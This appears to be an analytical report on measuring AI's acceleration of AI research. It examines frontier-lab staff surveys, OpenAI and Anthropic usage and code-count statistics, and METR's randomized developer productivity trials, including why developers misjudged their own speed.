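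The surveys are hard to compare with one another even without the 12x. The median doubled from 2x in the February system card to 4x in the March poll. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had also surveyed 130 people instead of 16, and the March question compared the model with no AI at all. The August 2025 average of 1.5x is also hard to compare with later results, because the top answer was "more than 100%", so the survey could not have shown a 4x speedup even if everybody at Anthropic had one. The gain probably grew after August, since the models improved a great deal, but these surveys can't establish by how much.

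### What a good survey question contains

Most of these problems would be cheap to fix. A reader can check any new survey from a frontier lab for the following:

- **A defined set of work.** The question names a period and says whether it covers coding alone or everything a person does, including meetings, reading and waiting for experiments.
- **Speed and value, asked separately.** When METR asked technical workers about both, the median gain was 3x for speed but only 1.4–2x for value.
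- **A named baseline.** "Without any AI" and "with last year's model" are both usable, but "than before" is not. If the baseline is no AI, the question says whether to assume that people are still in practice at working without it.
- **Extra work counted on its own.** Respondents estimate how much of their work they would have skipped without AI, and how much it is worth compared with their other work.
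- **Room for every answer.** People can enter any number, including one below 1x. For questions about probability, they can choose 1% as easily as 50%.
- **Neutral wording.** Neither the title nor the introduction suggests which answer the company expects or hopes for.
- **Some protection for the respondent.** Answers are anonymous, or an outside organization collects them.
- **The same follow-up for everyone.** If the company asks people to reconsider, it includes those who gave reassuring answers, and it publishes the original answers alongside the revised ones.
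- **A full account of the method.** The company publishes the exact question, how it chose the respondents, how many declined, how long they had used the model, and the spread of answers as well as the average.

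## Reading usage logs and counts of code

Company logs avoid several weaknesses of staff surveys. They cover nearly everyone, including people who would ignore a questionnaire, and they don't rely on anyone's memory. A lab can also apply the same counting rule every month. But logs record only what happened with AI, not how the same month would have gone without it, and the easiest things to count are mostly activity, which may not lead to better models.

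The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In June it released a study of how people use Codex, its coding agent. It then published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), the first on September 6 and the second in November. Anthropic published its counts of code in *When AI builds itself*.

OpenAI divides its November measures into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs such as hours of agent use are easy to count but are weak evidence of research progress. Of the three outputs, two are lines of code and experiments, and only the third, OpenAI's result on a capability index, measures whether its models improved.

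| Measure | What it counts | What could raise it without faster research | Likely error if read as a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily spending on agents | Agent use, valued at the prices customers pay | More expensive models; agents that produce more text | Far too high |
| Agent-workdays | Hours that agents run, divided by eight | Slow agents, failed attempts, long spells of monitoring | Probably too high, but could be too low |
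| Code merged per engineer | Lines that enter the company's codebase | Longer code; work of little value | Too high |
| Experiments per person | Experiments, divided by the number of people running them | More computing power; smaller experiments | Probably too high |
| Unaided success rate | Share of delegated tasks that agents finish without human help | Easier tasks; better choices about what to delegate | Either way: the rise may be too large, but the level leaves out partial help |
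| Share of work led by AI | Tasks that AI mostly completes from a broad prompt | Generous ratings by the AI that does the rating | Unclear |

### Spending on agents

The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth just over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the October figure was 62% above September's. At the 90th percentile, use was worth $23,000 a day, up 105% in a month. Research is very unlikely to have sped up by nearly that much in a month. OpenAI says the rise may reflect more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, as well as more activity.

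These amounts are what an outside customer would pay, not what OpenAI spent. If a company did pay $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, the spending would be good evidence of value, because few managers would pay that for a tool that saved each researcher a few minutes. OpenAI's staff don't have to justify their usage at those prices. Virtualization Review's (2026) account of the June study lists cheap extra usage among the reasons that OpenAI is an unusually favorable place for agents, along with staff who know the models well and an employer that encourages their use. OpenAI could use the chips for other work, so its willingness to devote them to agents is some evidence that agents help, but it doesn't show how much an extra hour of agent time is worth.

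Growth rates are even harder to interpret, because most people started from very little use. OpenAI found that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same months, use rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. If growth in use measured productivity gains, support staff would have gained more from a coding agent than engineers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the chart of median daily spending, which stays roughly level into July and then climbs steeply, so the 56-fold rise by June must have started near zero.

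The June study also found that Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% at other organizations and 16.5% among individual users. OpenAI's staff could still be using ChatGPT regularly, because one request to an agent can set off hours of work and produce far more text than a chatbot's answer. A small number of such requests can therefore make up most of the total.

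A hypothetical question in the November report gives better evidence of the agents' value than usage does. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that 101 people responded and that the question covered three months of access. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If six people with the agents would do as well as ten without them, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. This is still a self-report, and it would overstate the gain if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. It is also unclear whether they pictured working with older agents or with none. Even so, the implied gain is much smaller than the growth in usage would suggest.

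### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not a threefold speedup

OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours its agents ran and dividing by eight, so the figure measures running time, not output. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

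Suppose a researcher works eight hours while agents run for a combined 24.8 hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays. The agents spend 12 hours watching training runs, which saves the researcher one hour of checking. They spend another 8 hours on attempts the researcher throws away. In the remaining 4.8 hours, they write code that would have taken the researcher eight hours by hand. The researcher spends three hours instructing the agents and reviewing their work, and five hours on other things.

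That day produces 14 hours of work by the old standard: five from the researcher, one from the monitoring and eight from the coding. The speed uplift is 14 divided by the day's 8 hours, or 1.75x. If the same 4.8 hours of coding had replaced 30 hours of human work, the uplift would have been 4.5x, but the number of agent-workdays would still have been 3.1.

If an hour of agent time were worth exactly an hour of human time, the total would be 4.1 times what people could do alone, not 3.1 times, because the people are still working too. A better agent can also lower the count, because it finishes the same job sooner. The figure could therefore understate the gain, but it probably overstates it, since monitoring is one of the uses that has grown most and agents still fail at many of their longer tasks. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures.

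The 3.1 is also a total for the whole organization, so a few heavy users can raise it. Antoine Buteau, who summarized the June study on his website, reports that the median OpenAI employee ran Codex tasks for 2.5 hours on June 11, while someone at the 99th percentile ran them for 71 hours, or almost nine agent-workdays. People can exceed 24 hours in a day by running several agents at once. During the study week, 28.6% of staff managed five or more at the same time. By the autumn, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. OpenAI's September chart of simultaneous use also counted subagents, which other agents start, so a researcher could appear to be managing four agents after launching only one.

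### Lines of code

Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they used to, but it gives two baselines for this figure. In one version, engineers ship 8x as much code per quarter on average as in 2021–2025. In the other, the typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The baselines differ because output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025. If output in 2025 had been twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

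That discrepancy is minor compared with the problem that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful work. An agent may write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, or write a new function instead of reusing an old one. Counting merged changes instead avoids rewarding long code, but that count rises whenever somebody splits the same work into smaller changes.

A rough check suggests that the line count includes more than ordinary programming. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. If the share were exactly 80%, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of it themselves. That is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review. Claude's share would have to be at least 87.5% for people to be writing no more code than they did in 2024. Either the true share is well above 80%,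 or nobody typed some of the remaining lines, such as those in files that other software generates.

Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, so lines of code from the two periods are not equally valuable. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report were still complaining about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

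Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but like other work people would have skipped without AI, they were probably worth less than the time they would have taken by hand.

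Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines of code, which makes deliberate padding unlikely. It still calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

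### Experiments and requests for help

In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Counting experiments measures research more closely than counting lines of code, because an experiment tests something. The number rose alongside the adoption of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, and more chips let people run more experiments even if they work no faster. If computing power per person doubled while experiments rose by half, each experiment would be using more computing power, and the increase in experiments would be weak evidence that AI had helped.

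A simple count also gives a short test on a small model the same weight as a long run on a large one. This matters especially for August. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If those models were smaller, the same chips could run more experiments, and the count could have risen without anyone working faster.

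A fall in requests for help is better evidence that agents removed a real obstacle. OpenAI researchers used to ask other teams for help with research infrastructure, in an internal channel or at regular office hours. In 2026, posts in that channel declined, fewer people came to office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers had no reason to ask for less help just to improve the statistics, so the most likely explanation is that agents now solve many of these problems. The decline doesn't measure how many hours this saves, or how often researchers used to get stuck for long.

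### Tasks that agents finish

Success rates are more informative than counts of activity because they measure whether agents do what researchers ask. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task in its work sessions and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may have raised or lowered the rates.

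In November OpenAI used an updated method to look at tasks that agents finished without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates can rise even if the agents stay the same, because researchers learn which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns about this. In its results from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the average would be 52%. If 70% of the requests were for monitoring, the same agents would average 63%.

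Converting a success rate into a speedup also requires knowing what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes the researcher 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher otherwise has to start again by hand, the task takes just under two hours on average, a speedup of about 1.5x. At a 23% success rate, the speedup is only 1.1x. But if the researcher can fix each failed attempt with another half hour's work, a 46% success rate gives a speedup of about 5x. In this example, what happens after a failure matters more than how often the agent fails, and the published rates don't cover it.

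Anthropic reports a higher figure for Claude, which succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' results can't be compared directly, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long a person would need, and uses Claude to judge whether a session succeeded without corrections.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's logs contradict the most dramatic forecasts. He compares the logs with projections based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For 80% success, he calculates that the projected length is 33 times the length OpenAI sees in its own work for a matched model, which is about 12 minutes.

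Naam is right that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can score. But the comparison may understate what the agents can do, because some of the tasks researchers give them may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. OpenAI's November measure also counts an agent as failing if it needs one short correction, although it may have saved the researcher most of the time the task would have taken. The logs are good evidence against assuming that a model with a long benchmark horizon can do a researcher's work alone, but weaker evidence that researchers gain little from using one.

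### Choosing what to work on

Decisions about what to try leave little trace in usage data. OpenAI classified its agents' text by stage of research, using categories from the research group Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. That share understates planning's importance, because a decision that sets a month's work may take one sentence, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines.

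In interviews, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

Anthropic has also used session records to test Claude's judgment. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 were rated better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from its best model in April 2026 were rated better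 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful because both were tested on the same moments. However, Claude may rate its own suggestions too highly.

### Measures that would say more

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure is the most relevant to speed. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, so a large number of trivial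 jobs can't dominate the result the way they can in a simple count.

If the 26% took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it. Another weakness is that the ratings come partly from Claude.

Experiment counts would be much more useful if labs also published how much computing power the experiments used, because readers could then see whether researchers were testing more ideas with the same resources. A count of the experiments that led to a change in the next model would also help.

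Other proposals would track how researchers spend their time and how much of a lab's research budget goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labor. OpenAI's November report covers both subjects to some extent. It says that workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, which OpenAI links partly to new hires. That figure shows which topics people work on, but the hours they spend writing code, checking agents' work and waiting for results would be more useful for judging a speedup.

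If chips take up a growing share of a lab's spending, AI could be replacing human work, but the lab could also be training a larger model.

Testing AI on a fixed set of tasks would avoid the changing mix of tasks that makes success rates hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) proposed a new way to summarize how well an agent handles an optimization problem, and this method can be applied to existing AI research benchmarks. METR also notes that reports of AI's contributions favor successes, and that faster progress in capabilities becomes visible only after a lab has built the improved model. Labs that want early warning therefore need some measures of the research process itself.

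Toner and colleagues point out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI says labs should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, but it gave no date for its next update. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could start by having people rate a sample of the tasks behind the 26% figure and comparing the results with Claude's ratings.

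## The 2025 trial in which developers misjudged their speed

METR's randomized trial in early 2025 compared programmers' work with AI to similar work without it, a comparison that staff surveys and company logs lack. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 programmers completed 246 of their ordinary tasks, with AI allowed on some and not on others. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

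Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but they used artificial exercises such as writing a simple web server. Studies of real work had mostly counted lines of code or submitted changes, which have the same weaknesses as the labs' own counts. METR wanted to time real tasks that programmers had described before learning whether they could use AI.

### How the trial worked

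The participants were open-source developers who had, on average, worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, broken into pieces of two hours or less if possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then simulated a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. AI was allowed on 136 of the completed tasks and not on the other 110. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers could not make AI look productive by splitting a task into more pieces, but they could still do a task more thoroughly than planned.

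On tasks in the "AI allowed" group, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR gave everyone a short live training in Cursor. On the remaining tasks, developers could not use generative AI.

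When a developer was satisfied with a change, they submitted it to the project, where another programmer usually reviewed it and could ask for corrections. This limited how much time anyone could save by handing in careless work.

### Measuring time and estimating the effect

Developers recorded how long they worked on each task before submission and how long they spent on any corrections after review, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer. These times were self-reported, like the speedup estimates the trial discredited, but noting how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions. The developers also recorded their screens. On tasks with both measures, the recordings implied a slowdown of 25% and the developers' own times implied 24%.

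A simple comparison of averages gives a larger slowdown than the published one. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer than the others, but by chance they were also somewhat harder: developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. Allowing for that difference alone would reduce the 34% to about 22%. Becker and colleagues made the correction with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of AI from the effect of difficulty:

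log(actual time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

"AI allowed" is 1 for tasks where developers could use AI and 0 for the rest. The forecast is a proxy for difficulty, and d measures how closely actual times follow it. Using logarithms expresses the effect of AI as a percentage, so the same percentage can add a few minutes to a short task and half an hour to a long one. It also reduces the influence of a few very long tasks on the result. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is e to the power b, so a 19% increase corresponds to a b of about 0.17.

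METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase, so the data fit anything from a trivial slowdown to a severe one. Other ways of calculating the average effect produced similar results. The interval was somewhat wider under one method that allowed for the chance that a different set of developers would have given a different answer. Since the main interval already begins at 2%, the evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is fairly thin, though the evidence against a large speedup is much stronger.

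### The forecasts and the result

METR described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. They too expected AI to speed up the work, and their predictions were further off than the developers' own.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Approximate speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 1.6x |
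| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.6x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.3x |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

After the trial, the developers believed that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it, but the measured effect was equivalent to 119 minutes. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. After weeks of using AI, their estimate of the time it saved had fallen only from 24% to 20%.

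METR's own staff were surprised too. *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes David Rein, one of the METR paper's four authors, who had doubted the trial was worth running because he thought a significant speedup was obvious.

Although the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it (1 would be a perfect correlation). They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast time savings of about a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. So a self-report may be a reasonable guide to which tasks AI helps with most, even when it is badly wrong about the size of the gain.

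### Why the misjudgment is the stronger finding

The trial is best known for showing that AI slowed programmers down, but it also showed that they misjudged their speed, and the two results need not apply in the same settings. The slowdown depended on the particular tools, projects and people in the trial. The misjudgment arose because the programmers had to compare their work with how long it would have taken without AI, which they never observed, and people in nearly any job would face the same problem.

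METR (2025) considered leading its announcement with the developers' misjudgment, a finding it regarded as statistically stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere than the exact size of the slowdown. The most favorable end of the confidence interval is a 2% increase in time, still far from the 20% reduction that developers believed AI had given them. They would have overestimated AI's benefit even if it had made no difference or had saved them 5% of their time. METR still titled its main chart after the slowdown, because it trusted the measurement and thought a milder title would play down an unwelcome result.

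The evidence for this misjudgment has its own weaknesses. Each developer gave a single figure for all their tasks, so the 20% is an average of only 16 answers. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after developers finished their last task, so some had time to forget. The trial also compares averages, so a particular developer who reported a gain may well have had one.

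The factor of 1.5 doesn't work as a general discount on reported speedups either. A trial in which AI saved no time on average can't show how well people judge large savings, so a person who thinks AI makes them four times as fast might be wrong by a factor larger or smaller than 1.5.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Developers could choose whether to use AI, so they could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down. They probably kept using it because they thought it was helping, so their misjudgment helps explain the slowdown.

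Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged five likely to have contributed, including overoptimism, and six unlikely to have done so. The evidence for the other ten was unclear. They call this analysis speculative because dividing the 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each for firm conclusions.

**Familiar code.** An expert who already knows which line to change has little to gain from an assistant. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand their experience with that type of work and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on those needing little documentation. This evidence is moderate, but stronger than that for most of the other explanations, because the ratings came before the coin flip. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves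 a change) for the first time thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI, which fits the pattern but is another self-report.

The size and complexity of the projects may help explain why AI slowed the developers down. Developers complained that AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code or failed to edit very large files properly. The other evidence is a comparison with earlier experiments, in which AI had helped people write small new programs. Those experiments also used artificial tasks and people who did not know the code, so the comparison can't show how much project size mattered.

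Longtime contributors know things about a project that nobody has written down, such as why a strange-looking line of code has to stay so that older software keeps working. The models lacked this knowledge, and developers found it hard to put into a prompt. The only evidence that this slowed them down is what they told METR, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how much time they lost.

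The AI's output was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did it by hand. Screen recordings showed that, on tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

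METR's staff and contractors labeled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and used 84 of them in the analysis. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle slightly more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether waiting contributed to the slowdown, since some developers found it a nuisance and others hardly noticed it.

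Reviewing and waiting together take up about 13% of the time. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be about 15 minutes, leaving 104 for everything else, still more than the 100 it would have taken without AI. If those shares hold for the whole trial, any time AI saved on typing and searching must have been used up by prompting, idling and other work. But the recordings are an imperfect sample because METR labeled the shorter ones first.

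The data give little support to several more mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly used current models, and they rarely used AI when it was not allowed. METR found them doing so in 3 of the 54 recordings it labeled from such tasks. Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. Developers had committed to completing every task but left seven unfinished without AI and six with it. Those who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

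It is less clear whether developers did more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code may not do more. If AI had led developers to take on more, those who noticed this should have slowed down the most, but they slowed down less than the others.

### How a slower task can feel faster

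Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, trains AI models for a living and worked in the trial on GPT-NeoX, a project for training language models. He was among the minority whom AI sped up, and he had assumed it would speed up everyone else too. In an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement, he said people overestimate the gain "because it's so much fun to use AI". When a model eventually fixes a stubborn bug, the developer remembers enjoying the exchange and forgets how long it took.

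Anthony thinks the habit begins with chores such as documentation and simple tests, which a model may finish in ten seconds. That is so satisfying that people try the same approach on work the model can't do. After half an hour without success, many keep prompting rather than start again by hand, because of the time they have already put in. Anthony's own rule is to give the model ten minutes.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 30 minutes by hand. On six of them, AI cuts the time to 15 minutes. On the other four, the developer spends 35 minutes prompting, gives up, and does the task by hand in the usual 30. The ten tasks take 350 minutes instead of 300, or 17% longer, even though AI saved time on most of them. Someone who remembers six successes and four failures will probably conclude that AI helps.

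Distraction may add to the problem. According to Perrigo, Anthony also mentioned how easy it is to start scrolling through social media while a model works. Time lost that way may not feel like time spent on the task.

Some evidence from the trial supports this account. Developers were idle more often with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards, which suggests that they valued something about it. Some said the work took less effort, although others noticed no difference. If people judge their speed by how tired or bored they are, an easier hour will seem shorter. But METR did not test this directly, and Anthony was explaining a mistake that he had largely avoided himself.

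### Objections and METR's replies

The trial had only 16 developers, and about a quarter of them appear to have worked faster with AI. But METR randomized 246 tasks rather than the developers, so the comparison within this group is sounder than the headcount suggests. That doesn't make the group representative of programmers in general, and the paper does not claim that it is.

Many critics thought the developers had too little practice. Willison (2025), in a blog post named after the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor before. He suspected that the trial had mainly measured people who were just starting on a steep learning curve.

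Willison also published a reply from Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors. Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why this trial's result was different. More than 90% of the developers had used language models before, and outside reviewers had regarded prompting as the skill that mattered. The experts who made forecasts knew how much experience the developers had and still predicted a large gain. But Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, a possibility the trial could not test.

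The data are inconclusive on whether practice with AI tools makes developers faster. Developers did not visibly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor, and the results changed little when up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks were left out. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which critics took as a sign that practice helps. After the paper appeared online, Becker and colleagues learned that another developer had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

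More practice with AI could also erode developers' skill at working without it, which would inflate the speedup measured in a trial just as it can inflate staff estimates. Even if the objection is correct, it does little to support self-reports, because it implies that people who were losing time while learning the tool believed they were already saving time.

Other objections concern the selection of tasks and participants. Developers picked their own tasks and broke up the large ones, and one described the result as the usual work "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Small, clearly defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit experts, so Becker and colleagues could not say which way this biased the result. AI enthusiasts may also have declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI on half their tasks.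 METR heard of no such case while recruiting, though one participant later said they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason.

Some readers suspected that hourly pay encouraged developers to dawdle. METR had considered paying a bonus for each completed task instead, but expected developers to respond by splitting tasks further or lowering their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it could explain the slowdown only if developers dawdled more when they had AI. That is possible, since waiting for a model gives them an excuse to, but there is no evidence of it in the trial. Developers also knew what METR was studying, and a few said this had led them to use AI too much. The results for those few did not clearly differ from the results for developers who used AI as they normally would.

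The most serious limitation of the slowdown finding is its date. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, and the paper warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same projects. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a solution for some of these projects on their own, but they left out tests and documentation or broke the style rules. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in the trial, though its follow-up experiment could not reliably measure how much more.

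## Trials and surveys since the 2025 trial

METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, as developers were taking up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

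### METR's second experiment

The experiment covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR kept the method of the first trial but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x.

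The 18% is a speedup, but other writers have disagreed about this, partly because METR called it "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would mean a slowdown. METR was giving the change in time, on the same scale as the 19% increase in the first trial, so a negative number means that the work took less time. It also introduced the figures as "some evidence for speedup". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged since the first trial, perhaps because of the confusing sign. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts announcing an 18% productivity boost. He was right that METR did not stand behind the number, although the number is a speedup.

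Both intervals include zero, so even without METR's other doubts, the data could not rule out that AI made no difference. The gap between the two groups may also be due to chance. If large, mature projects were the main reason for the slowdown in the first trial, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, because some of the new developers worked on smaller and younger code. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap too much for this to count as evidence against that explanation.

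### Why METR distrusts its own estimates

The experiment required developers to do about half of their work without AI, and a growing share refused. One member of the original group was "torn" between helping with the research and wanting to use AI. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. If they are even partly right about how much it helps them, the experiment lost the developers with the largest gains, and its estimate is too low.

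Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks also makes the estimate too low, and even one can make a large difference. For example, if a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way, plus one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, all ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a speed uplift of 1.9x. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured gain is zero.

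Agents made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer does two one-hour tasks in the same hour and logs an hour for each, the log won't show the hour saved. A developer who logs only the minutes spent on each task may forget brief interruptions to check on an agent, which would make AI look faster than it is.

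Several smaller problems add to the uncertainty:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI looks quicker than it was, and the estimate is too low.
- Some said that the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The estimate is too low if AI led them to do more thorough work, and too high if it led them to accept worse code.
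- Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents. The time saved on those tasks may then exceed the value gained.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 probably made the first two problems worse, since it left developers with less compensation for giving up a favorite tool. It also makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR attributes them mainly to rising expectations of AI, but some developers who refused might have accepted the old rate.

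METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real speedup. It thought that a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI, whose work most resembles that of frontier lab staff.

A blogger who writes as TFD used METR's released data to look for signs of what was missing. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most had an estimated cut of 25%. So AI seems to have helped more where developers expected it to, as in the first trial. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference,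 and did not calculate how uncertain these figures are.

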